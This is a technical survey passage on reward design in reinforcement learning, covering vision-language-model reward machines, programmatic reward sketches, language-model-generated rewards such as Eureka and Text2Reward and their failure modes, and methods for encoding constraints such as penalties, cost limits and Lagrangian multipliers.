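The Python functions in ARM-FM read the environment's internal data, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to detect events instead. A language model first writes a list of propositions that all the tasks share, then splits each task into subtasks, writes a small machine for each subtask and combines the machines. The vision-language model marks the steps in recorded episodes at which each proposition is true.

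Such a model is unreliable when asked directly how far a task has progressed. It may give an image a higher score just because the image comes later in the sequence, and a single image doesn't show what happened before. With a reward machine, the model only has to identify what is in the image, and the machine keeps track of the history.

The labels contain errors, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues also keep a probability for each machine state. They add two kinds of knowledge from a description of the environment. The machines include physical preconditions even if the task doesn't mention them. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false "drawer open" label can't complete the task while the machine is waiting for the drawer to be unlocked. The program also considers which propositions occur together. If every object has a colour and a shape, a detected shape without any colour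 is probably a mistake.

A shaping reward gives the agent feedback between events. The vision-language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and the program combines these estimates with a value for each machine state to get the potential. In the coffee task, with a discount of 0.9 per machine transition and γ = 0.99 per step, the potential would rise from 0.81 to about 0.89 as an agent without coffee approached the coffee machine. It would be 0.9 once the agent had coffee and would approach 1 as the agent neared the office. Camacho and colleagues use the negative of such values, but here the sign is positive so that progress earns a reward immediately.

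The recorded episodes can be reused for several tasks, because only the machine and the rewards change. If the agent learns by acting, querying the model at every step is too slow, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues train a small classifier on the model's labels and use that instead. They tested the method on gridworld navigation, robot manipulation and collecting objects in a three-dimensional world. In all three, it had a higher success rate than earlier methods that take rewards from vision-language models. The shaping reward made learning faster but did not change the final performance.

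The method still needs some human labels. To update the probabilities, the program needs the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates for each proposition, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate by comparing the detector's output with correct labels on some of the episodes. The probabilities account only for errors in the detector's output. If the language model wrote a machine for the wrong task, the program would track the agent's progress through that task instead.

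## Reward functions written as programs, by people and by language models

A reward machine specifies which events earn a reward, but someone still has to choose the size of each reward. The machine can also store only a fixed amount of information about the past. A programmatic reward, which is a reward function written as a readable program, can store as much as it needs, but the reward sizes are still hard to choose. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) proposed that a person write the structure of the program and an algorithm find the numbers.

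### A program with holes

The designer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes, written ?₁, ?₂ and so on, in place of some of its numbers. The designer also writes symbolic constraints, which are inequalities on the values of the holes. Filling the holes with any numbers that satisfy these constraints gives a valid reward function.

Zhou and Li's main example is DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. By default, the agent is rewarded only at the goal. The sketch responds to five events.

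| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | ?₁ |
| Unlocks the door | ?₂ |
| Closes the door | ?₃, or 0 if the penalties for closing it would exceed ?₂ in total |
| Picks up the key | ?₄, or 0 if the agent has already unlocked the door |
| Drops the key | ?₅, or 0 if the agent has already unlocked the door |

The constraints make ?₁ the largest number and ?₂ the second largest. Closing the door must not earn a positive reward, but the penalty should be mild, because an agent that is still learning might otherwise avoid the door. The inequality printed for the mild penalty, ?₃ + ?₂ ≤ 0, would make the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking the door, so its sign is probably a misprint.

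### The agent that keeps dropping its key

The remaining constraint concerns the key. Suppose the designer chooses 1 for the goal, 0.5 for unlocking the door, 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it. These numbers look reasonable, since dropping the key costs something and the goal earns the most. But with γ = 0.99, picking up the key and dropping it again earns 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.401, and the agent can repeat this every two steps. Doing so forever is worth

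0.401 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 20

Completing the task is worth at most 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the best policy never unlocks the door.

The inequality that forbids this is

?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0

The penalty for dropping the key must be at least as large as the bonus for picking it up. An agent holding the key then gains nothing by dropping it and picking it up again, because this adds ?₅ + γ?₄ to its return, which can't be above zero. With a bonus and a penalty of 0.5 each, for example, it adds −0.005.

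Like the similar rule for ARM-FM's generated machines, the inequality removes the loop but doesn't give policy invariance.

### What a program can store, and what that costs

In KeyCorridor, a harder MiniGrid task, the agent searches several rooms for a key and then picks up a ball in a locked room. The sketch for this task stores the position of every door the agent has opened, so only the first opening of each door can earn a reward. A reward machine would need a separate state for each set of opened doors, so no single machine could work for every possible number of doors.

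The sketch for ObstructedMaze, where boxes hide the keys and balls block the doors, can change past rewards. When the agent unlocks a door, the program cancels the rewards it has given since the previous unlocking and gives new rewards to the steps that helped, such as opening the box that held the key. The program can do this because it computes the rewards after the agent has collected its experience, whereas a reward machine outputs each reward immediately and can't revise it.

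This freedom makes programs harder to analyse than reward machines. Software can list every loop in a reward machine and check whether its rewards add up to more than zero. It can also compute a potential from the machine, or look up what a step would have earned in another machine state. No method can do this for every program, since a program with two counters can carry out any computation. A person can check the key rule in DoorKey by reading a few lines, but the ObstructedMaze sketch is harder to check because it has about 40 lines and 12 holes.

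As with a reward machine, the agent needs some of the information in the program's memory, so Zhou and Li's agents used either a recurrent network or the last four observations.

A reward machine can be written as a sketch, with a variable for the machine state and a hole for the reward on each transition. Zhou and Li use this to criticise two common ways of choosing its rewards. Rewarding only the completion of the task gives no guidance when completion is rare. The shaping method of Camacho and colleagues gives rewards on all transitions, but ignores how likely each transition is in the environment. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or through an intermediate event that is easy to reach but seldom leads to completion. A reward for that event may keep the agent on the worse route for many episodes, even if shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

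### Filling the holes from demonstrations

Zhou and Li find the numbers from recordings of an expert doing the task. They assume that the expert behaves well under some way of filling the holes. For a given set of numbers, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its total reward, multiplied by a factor for how likely the environment is to produce it. Other things being equal, a trajectory with 1 more unit of reward is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The method searches for numbers that make the expert's trajectories likely, by repeating these steps:

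1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy.
2. The program computes rewards for the resulting trajectories, using the numbers that currently seem best, and the agent updates its policy with PPO or a similar algorithm.
3. A small network called the sampler proposes 16 sets of numbers, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread it has learned.
4. Another network learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's.
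5. The sampler shifts toward sets of numbers that make this network confuse the two. Because the trajectories come from the agent's policy, the method reweights them according to how likely they would be under each proposed set.
6. If the mean of the distribution violates a constraint, a large penalty pushes it back.

At the end, the sampler's mean fills the holes in the sketch. The method needs a sampler because a sketch can contain conditions such as "if the penalties exceed ?₂", where a tiny change in a hole makes the reward jump, so it can't simply follow a gradient. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the final numbers satisfy the constraints, but a designer can easily check them.

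Zhou and Li used ten demonstrations in each of the three tasks. In an 8-by-8 DoorKey grid, agents trained this way learned in fewer steps than agents trained with the default reward. GAN-GCL and GAIL learn a reward or policy from the same demonstrations without a sketch. Their scores stayed close to zero in DoorKey, and they also failed in KeyCorridor. One demonstration worked as well as ten in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but ObstructedMaze required at least six.

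The learned programs also worked in larger versions of the same tasks. In a nine-room ObstructedMaze, for example, agents rewarded by a program learned in a two-room one did better than agents with the default reward. This is an advantage of rewarding events rather than positions. But the agents with the default reward had none of the knowledge in the sketch, so the comparison doesn't show how much the learned numbers contribute.

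A further test addresses this by filling the holes with random numbers that satisfy the constraints. Zhou and Li tried three such sets per task:

| Task | Result with random valid numbers |
|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 by 16 | Faster than the default reward, slower than the learned numbers |
| KeyCorridor | Slower than the default reward |
| ObstructedMaze | Competitive at first, but performance tended to fall later in training |

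The KeyCorridor result is the most informative. The program had the right structure and its numbers satisfied every constraint, but the agents would have learned faster without it. The constraints exclude values that the designer knows to be bad, but many of the remaining values are also bad.

The constraints still helped the search. Without them, the method learned DoorKey only about as fast as an agent with the default reward. In KeyCorridor, training was less stable with constraints on only the signs of the numbers than with the full set, which also constrained how the numbers compared with one another.

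### Eureka and Text2Reward

A person still has to write the sketch, and Zhou and Li say they want to reduce this effort next. Language models can write the whole program, including the numbers. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code without its reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python, and the system trained a policy with each one that ran. It then scored the policies with a fitness function supplied by people, such as whether the robot had completed the task.

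GPT-4 then received the best reward function and a text summary of how each part of the reward and the fitness score had changed during training. A part that never changes, for example, is probably not guiding the agent. GPT-4 wrote 16 revised versions, and the cycle ran for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, producing up to 400 reward functions per task.

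Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. On the nine tasks from one of the two benchmarks, leaving the details of the reward's parts out of the summary lowered the average score by 28.6%. Eureka also produced a reward for turning a pen to random orientations. A simulated robot hand trained first on this reward then learned to spin the pen continuously, which it could not learn from scratch.

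The comparison with human designers was not quite even. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among many reward functions using the same fitness function that determined the final score. However, Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned for the human-written rewards.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used people's comments instead of a fitness function to guide revisions. GPT-4 wrote the reward code from a compact description of the environment. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. A user could then watch a video of the trained robot and comment on it. For example, a four-legged robot trained to lie down lay the wrong way up until a user's comment corrected it.

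Even without comments, the generated rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. The system also taught simulated robots six new movements, including a backflip, with success rates of at least 94%. The researchers judged these successes themselves from videos, because there were no expert-written rewards to compare against.

### How generated rewards fail

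These studies mainly measured how well generated rewards work. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines why some fail. Its main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for PPO agents in nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per method in most cases.

One common failure is reward flooding, in which a small reward on every step outweighs the reward for finishing. In an 8-by-8 DoorKey grid, one generated function gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps moving forward on three of every four steps earns a total discounted reward of about 1.5, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

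*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that every component added to a shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit. This risk also applies to rewards written by language models, which can easily add components.

The other common failure is misreading the environment's interface. In MiniGrid, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent and action 2 moves it forward, but some generated functions treated the numbers as compass directions or read data fields that did not exist. Such a program may run without an error and still reward the wrong action. A rarer problem is a bonus too small to guide learning.

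To repair these failures, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes with each generated reward and measured its success rate and average shaped reward. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program warned the language model of possible reward hacking. If both measurements were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping was too weak. The model received the warning, the measurements, its old code and a list of common mistakes, then wrote a new version. After at most three revisions, the researchers trained a new agent for 3,000 episodes with the final reward.

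In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave one-time bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key forever would be worth 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in 29% of the test episodes. The first revision removed the repeated bonus and rewarded progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. Further revisions changed the bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long, and the final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

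The table gives average success rates for five of the nine MiniGrid tasks.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

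In LavaGap and FourRooms, which are navigation tasks without keys, every kind of shaping did worse on average than no shaping. In KeyCorridor, the result varied a lot, and a repeat with five runs reached only 55.2%.

The 58.3% for a single attempt at DoorKey also combines very different results, since some functions led to success almost every time and others almost never. The researchers trained agents with every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only five functions (95% interval: 66% to 100%). For this task, fixing or discarding a bad function should therefore help much more than repeating the training.

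### What the revisions contribute

The improvement from 58.3% to 97.6% is between two methods that differ in several ways. The method with revised rewards used more training episodes, and its model was given a list of common mistakes that the one-attempt model was not. The researchers tested these differences separately.

Extra training explains little of the improvement. Given as many total episodes as the revision method used, agents without shaping reached 4.7% in DoorKey, and agents with a reward from one attempt reached 57.9%.

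The list of mistakes matters more. When the model received only the measurements and a request to improve the reward, success was 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding the list without the warnings about the current function raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. The full method did better still, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Generating three independent functions and keeping the best also worked well, with 92.3% in DoorKey and 60.1% in KeyCorridor.

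The strictest test gave the model the same information from the start, including a complete description of the interface and the list of mistakes. In each pair of runs, one run trained the agent with the first reward function and the other used a revised version, with the same random seed. The researchers tested three language models on two tasks, with ten pairs each.

| Model | Task | First function | After revision |
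|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. This is only weak evidence that revision doesn't help, because the test had little power. For example, revision improved four pairs for Opus 5 in KeyCorridor and left six unchanged. With only four pairs that differ, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so the result could not have been significant even without the correction.

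With complete instructions, Haiku's first reward functions for DoorKey averaged 79.2%, up from 58.3% before, and none of the functions in this test used a wrong action number or a nonexistent field. Much of the apparent benefit of revision therefore seems to come from telling the model how the environment works and what to avoid.

Another test with Haiku used a small Eureka-style search that generated two reward functions, kept the better one, revised it twice without warnings and trained with the best version. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, the search averaged 98.4% in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor. Revision with warnings averaged 94.6% and 46.5%, but neither difference was significant.

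The warnings can also do harm. Two running tasks for simulated robots reward speed and have no success event. The program recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of about 2,000, so it reported reward hacking in every round. In response, the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working. Replacing this check with one based on the trend in rewards stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. For one of the robots, training longer with the original reward worked much better than using any of the generated rewards.

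### Watching what the agent does

A success rate doesn't show how the agent completed the task. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Trained with a reward written by Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The task still counted as complete, so the fitness score didn't indicate that Eureka should change the reward.

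The Reward Design Agent adds GPT-5, a model that can interpret video. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, each with a part for every subtask. After policies are trained on these functions, it analyzes videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the code, for five rounds in all.

In one round of the package task, the robot leaned its upper body against the box. Because the hands were barely touching the box, the model changed the reward for moving it forward, multiplying that reward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. Pushing without both hands then earned none of it. The box had been reaching the target since early in the search, but the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

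Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 table-top tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, giving Eureka the same model and amount of compute.

| Method | Table-top: follows instruction | Table-top: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

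Most of the gain came from watching the videos. In a test on two of the tasks, adding this to a version of Eureka raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82. Then splitting the instruction into subtasks raised that score only to 0.84, but it raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

GPT-4.1, rather than a person, rated how well the robots followed their instructions in videos. It may overlook the same mistakes as GPT-5, which comes from the same company. The results also rest on three training runs per task. The method needs many candidates, each with its own training run. With one candidate per round instead of eight, the success rate on the two test tasks fell from 1 to 0.20.

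The subtask rewards could also work against each other. In a basketball task, the robot had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket, but the rewards for catching discouraged it from trying to throw. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input, which a reward machine's state provides.

### Can the model also decide what counts as success?

Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, especially for teams of agents, because people can describe what they want in ordinary language and leave the rest to a language model. They rely largely on the results of Eureka and similar systems. They propose five experiments to test the argument but report no results.

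Eureka still needs people to write the fitness function. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to remove this requirement with LEARN-Opt, described in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. The system starts from a written description of the robot and the goal. Language models write the reward functions and three separate programs that evaluate the results and vote on the best candidate.

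The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and a newer version of Eureka ten times each on five simulated control tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. They then trained new agents with each resulting reward, on random seeds that the search had not used. In every task, both systems' rewards did worse on average than the simulator's default reward. For a four-legged robot that had to run forward, the default reward led to an average speed of 7.04, compared with 5.55 for Eureka's rewards and 5.30 for LEARN-Opt's.

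The best of the ten rewards did much better, beating the default in four of the five tasks for each system. In the running task, it reached 7.82 for Eureka and 8.07 for LEARN-Opt. A larger language model might need fewer attempts.

But Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best of the ten using performance measures they wrote themselves. When they also gave LEARN-Opt these measures during its search, its average speed in the running task rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the default reward. So the results still depended on people specifying what counts as good performance, even though language models wrote the reward functions.

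## Can a reward encode a constraint?

Designers have four main ways to impose a constraint:

- A penalty subtracts a number from the reward each time the agent breaks the rule.
- A failure state ends the episode when the agent breaks the rule, so the agent can't earn anything more.
- A cost limit keeps the rule separate from the reward. Each violation has a cost, say 1, and the agent looks for the highest return among the policies whose expected cost stays within a limit. An MDP with such costs and limits is called a constrained MDP.
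- Shielding blocks forbidden actions before the agent can take them.

| Method | With the best policy | During training | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The agent keeps the rule only if the penalty has a suitable size | No guarantee | How much the agent could gain by breaking the rule, and how risky the alternatives are |
| Failure state | A violation ends all further reward, but the agent may still risk one | No guarantee | How to detect a violation and end the episode |
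| Cost limit | The average cost is within the limit | Usually no guarantee | What average cost is acceptable |
| Shielding | The agent never takes a blocked action | The same | Which actions can lead to a violation |

### A detour with a small risk

Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.9. The short route takes 4 steps and enters a forbidden cell on step 2. The detour takes 10 steps, but on step 5 the agent slips into a forbidden cell with probability 0.1, after which it continues to the goal. The agent can also stay where it is, for a return of 0. With a penalty P for each trespass, the two routes are worth

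short route: 0.9³ − 0.9 × P = 0.729 − 0.9P

detour: 0.9⁹ − 0.1 × 0.9⁴ × P = 0.387 − 0.066P

The detour is better than the short route if P is above about 0.41, and better than staying put if P is below about 5.9. In the earlier decoration example, any sufficiently large penalty worked because the clean route had no risk. Here the detour also carries some risk, so a cautious designer who sets the penalty at 10 gets an agent that never moves.

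If the detour takes 30 steps instead of 10, its goal reward shrinks to 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, and no penalty makes it the best choice.

| Penalty | Short route | 30-step detour | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.279 | 0.014 | 0 | Short route |
| 0.75 | 0.054 | −0.002 | 0 | Short route |
| 1 | −0.171 | −0.019 | 0 | Staying put |

The detour needs a penalty above 0.82 to beat the short route and below 0.72 to beat staying put.

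A failure state handles both versions. The short route now earns nothing, while the detour succeeds with probability 0.9 and is worth 0.349 with 10 steps or 0.042 with 30. But the agent still trades risk against speed. It would prefer a 4-step route with a 50% chance of trespass to the 10-step detour, because the shorter route would be worth 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.365. A per-step penalty can also make failure attractive. With a penalty of 0.1, the 10-step detour is worth about −0.28, whereas walking straight into the forbidden cell ends the episode at −0.19. Fatal states caused a related problem under shaping, where stepping into lava earned an immediate reward.

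If the agent's policy has to be deterministic, a limit of 0.1 on the probability of trespass rules out the short route and selects the detour, even when the detour takes 30 steps. But constrained MDPs also allow random policies. An agent could toss a weighted coin at the start, take the short route with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay put. This policy meets the limit and is worth 0.073, more than the 0.047 for the 30-step detour. Both policies trespass in 10% of episodes, but the detour does so by slipping and the random policy does so on purpose, which most people would see as different. A 10-step detour is worth 0.387, more than the random policy.

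A shield would block the step into the forbidden cell on the short route. If it blocked every action that could lead to a trespass, it would also block the slippery step, and the agent would stay put. To allow the detour, the shield's designer would have to know the chance of slipping and decide that 10% is acceptable.

### When every route may pass through a bad state

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the right penalty depends on a probability that the agent is supposed to learn. The agent must maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever being in a bad state. One action always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other leads through a safe state to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever. The second action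 is better for any p below 1, because the first always passes through a bad state.

With γ = 0.8, a goal reward of 1 and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, the actions are worth

first action: 0.8 − r

second action: 0.8 × (1 − p) − p × 5r

The 5r is the discounted total of a penalty of r at every step forever. If p = 0.1, the second action is better for any r above 0.16. If p = 0.3, the second action has an expected penalty of 1.5r, compared with r for the first, so increasing r only makes the second action look worse, even though it is the right one. Only a negative r would work, and that would reward the agent for being in bad states.

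An ordinary reward depends on the current step, so the return can reflect only how often the agent is expected to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. But the aim of avoiding a bad state depends on whether the agent ever visits it. The return and the aim can therefore rank policies differently when the agent can't be sure of avoiding the bad state.

A reward machine can remove this difficulty with one bit of memory. It uses one state for "no violation yet" and another for "violation", and rewards reaching the goal only if no violation has occurred. The first action is then worth 0 and the second 0.8 × (1 − p), so the second is better for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues get this memory from a temporal logic whose operators expire with a fixed probability at each step, much like discounting. In the earlier example, the same memory makes the 30-step detour the best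 choice. It gives the same values as a failure state, but the episode doesn't have to end.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, a better-designed reward cannot replace memory. The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, it gives an environment and a task that no Markovian reward expresses.

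Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one per direction, but no Markovian reward gives these four a higher value than all the others.

In another of their examples, a robot passes through two rooms and has to leave the light on in exactly one of them. Its state is only the room it is in. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for leaving the light on and off in the first room, and a₂ and b₂ the discounted rewards for the second. The acceptable policies are worth a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. The unacceptable ones, with both lights on or both off, are worth a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones. A reward machine solves the problem by recording what the robot did in the first room.

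Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A further test used a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent chose a move that could not lead into it and relied on slipping to make progress. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire did not quite produce these policies, but a reward from the algorithm did.

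The algorithm needs the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent usually has to learn. A reward that works in one environment also may not work in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### A limit is not a price

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that combine several rewards. Because training rarely finds the exact optimum, they require the combined reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones. They prove that a Markovian reward can do this only if the combined goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

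Skalse and Abate show that a limit on the probability of trespassing has no equivalent Markovian reward except in trivial cases, for example when every policy already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and we try to express it as a weighted sum of goal reward and a penalty for trespassing. Two policies that trespass with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 are both within the limit, so if they reach the goal equally well, neither is better, and the penalty must be zero. But if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, the policy with 0.2 is better however much more goal reward the other earns, so no finite penalty is large enough.

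The result depends on ranking all policies. A designer who only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal can always use a Markovian reward, for instance one that gives 1 for every action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Such a reward could make the agent follow the 30-step detour, so the earlier calculation shows a limit of penalties, not of all rewards. However, a designer who could write this reward would already know the route.

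Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about risk. Most people would rather have a certain 5 than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility function that grows more slowly as the amount increases. For γ of at least 0.5, if two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. So no new Markovian reward can have a return that equals a standard risk-averse utility of the old return on every conceivable trajectory. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markovian reward can't depend on this. In some environments, such as those where the agent never returns to an earlier state, a suitable reward exists, but writing it requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

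Rules about what must remain possible are also hard to express as a reward. An agent can satisfy "always be able to return to the start" without ever returning, as long as it avoids places with no way back. For any one environment, a designer can list those places and penalise entering them. The list may differ in another environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment.

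### What a reward machine can and can't fix

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal by the policy rankings each can express. Reward machines can handle the bad states, the single direction and the two lights because they track the history.

However, a reward machine can't express a limit on a probability. It gives each trajectory a return, and a policy's score is its average return. If clean trajectories score higher, a policy that is clean 95% of the time therefore scores higher than one that is clean 90% of the time, but a designer who sets the limit at 90% wants the two to count as equal. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function that scores single trajectories can express such a limit, including functions far more complex than reward machines.

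Reward machines also can't express sudden jumps in value. Suppose a policy breaks a safety rule with probability 0.0001 on every step. Over an infinite run it is certain to break the rule, so it scores 0 under the LTL formula "always stay safe", and a policy that never breaks the rule scores 1. With γ = 0.9, the first policy's expected discounted number of violations is only 0.001, so a reward machine that penalises each violation scores the two policies almost equally.

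*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) concludes that reward machines are less expressive than LTL because of the difficulty with infinite sequences, but Subramani and colleagues find that each can express objectives that the other can't. An LTL formula is either true or false for a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies as best, middle and worst, which is easy with numerical rewards.

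Risk aversion is a partial exception. If episodes have a fixed length, a reward machine could track the total reward so far and output the utility of the final total at the end. It would need a separate state for every possible total at every stage, so this is practical only for small tasks.

### The Lagrangian method

Since a limit can't in general be turned into a reward, algorithms for constrained MDPs treat the two separately. The most common approach is the Lagrangian method. Let J_R be a policy's expected return, J_C its expected cost and d the limit. The method looks for a policy that maximises

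J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is at least 0. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary penalty of λ per unit of cost, so PPO or another standard algorithm can do the learning. The difference is that the program adjusts λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty rises, and if it stays below the limit, the penalty falls.

An example is the 10-step detour with a limit of 0.1 on the probability of trespass, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0. For simplicity, this example assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. The limit is on a probability, so the cost is not discounted, and the detour becomes better than the short route at λ = 0.38 instead of 0.41. At first the agent takes the short route, which has a cost of 1, so each update raises λ by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After five updates λ is 0.45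 and the agent switches to the detour. Its cost is exactly 0.1, so λ stays at 0.45, which is a suitable penalty found without calculating the range.

With the 30-step detour, λ never settles. The agent takes the short route until λ rises above 0.729, then stops moving. Its cost is then 0, so λ falls by 0.01 per update. After nine updates, λ is low enough for the short route to be best again, and one more trespass raises it by 0.09. The agent therefore takes the short route in one of every ten rounds and never uses the detour. On average it behaves like the agent with the coin and meets the limit exactly, but at any moment its policy is either to always trespass or to never move.

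Real training can also oscillate because the policy takes time to respond to changes in λ. The program keeps increasing λ for as long as the agent exceeds the limit, so λ can overshoot. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used a PID update, a method from control engineering, to dampen the swings. It also takes into account the current size of the violation and how fast the cost is changing. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still found oscillations and frequent violations with both the basic and the PID update. Their own controller reduced violations by up to 74%.

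Another option is to penalise a policy only for the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth versions of this penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity. This is because the square of a small excess is tiny, so the agent can usually gain by going slightly over the limit. Large coefficients make learning noisier and can make the agent overly conservative.

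### Fixed and automatic penalties compared

Setting several fixed penalties by trial and error can fail completely. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a search over penalties for three rules at once, in which none of the 343 training runs produced an agent that both obeyed the rules and solved the task. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what appear to be the same experiments, in which an agent had to reach a goal and was penalized for not looking, being in lava and running out of energy. The lava rule caused particular trouble because it interfered with the main task. In the 2021 paper's Arena environment, an agent with automatically adjusted multipliers performed well and met all the constraints.

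A larger comparison is less favourable to automatic adjustment. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) carried out 2,480 training runs with PPO agents on eight simulated robot tasks, four about navigation and four about moving fast within a speed limit. They tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each task, then compared the best one for a given cost limit with the basic update and the PID update.

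The table counts the navigation tasks, out of four, in which the average cost at the end of training was within the limit.

| Multiplier | Cost limit 10 | Cost limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 2 | 2 |
| Basic update | 4 | 1 |
| PID update | 1 | 3 |

Some misses were small. With a limit of 25, the basic update missed in three tasks, with average costs between 25.4 and 26.7. But in one task with a limit of 10, the PID update ended with an average cost of 27.5. Its return there was also much higher than the basic update's (22.3 compared with 6.6), so comparing returns alone would have favoured the method that exceeded the limit.

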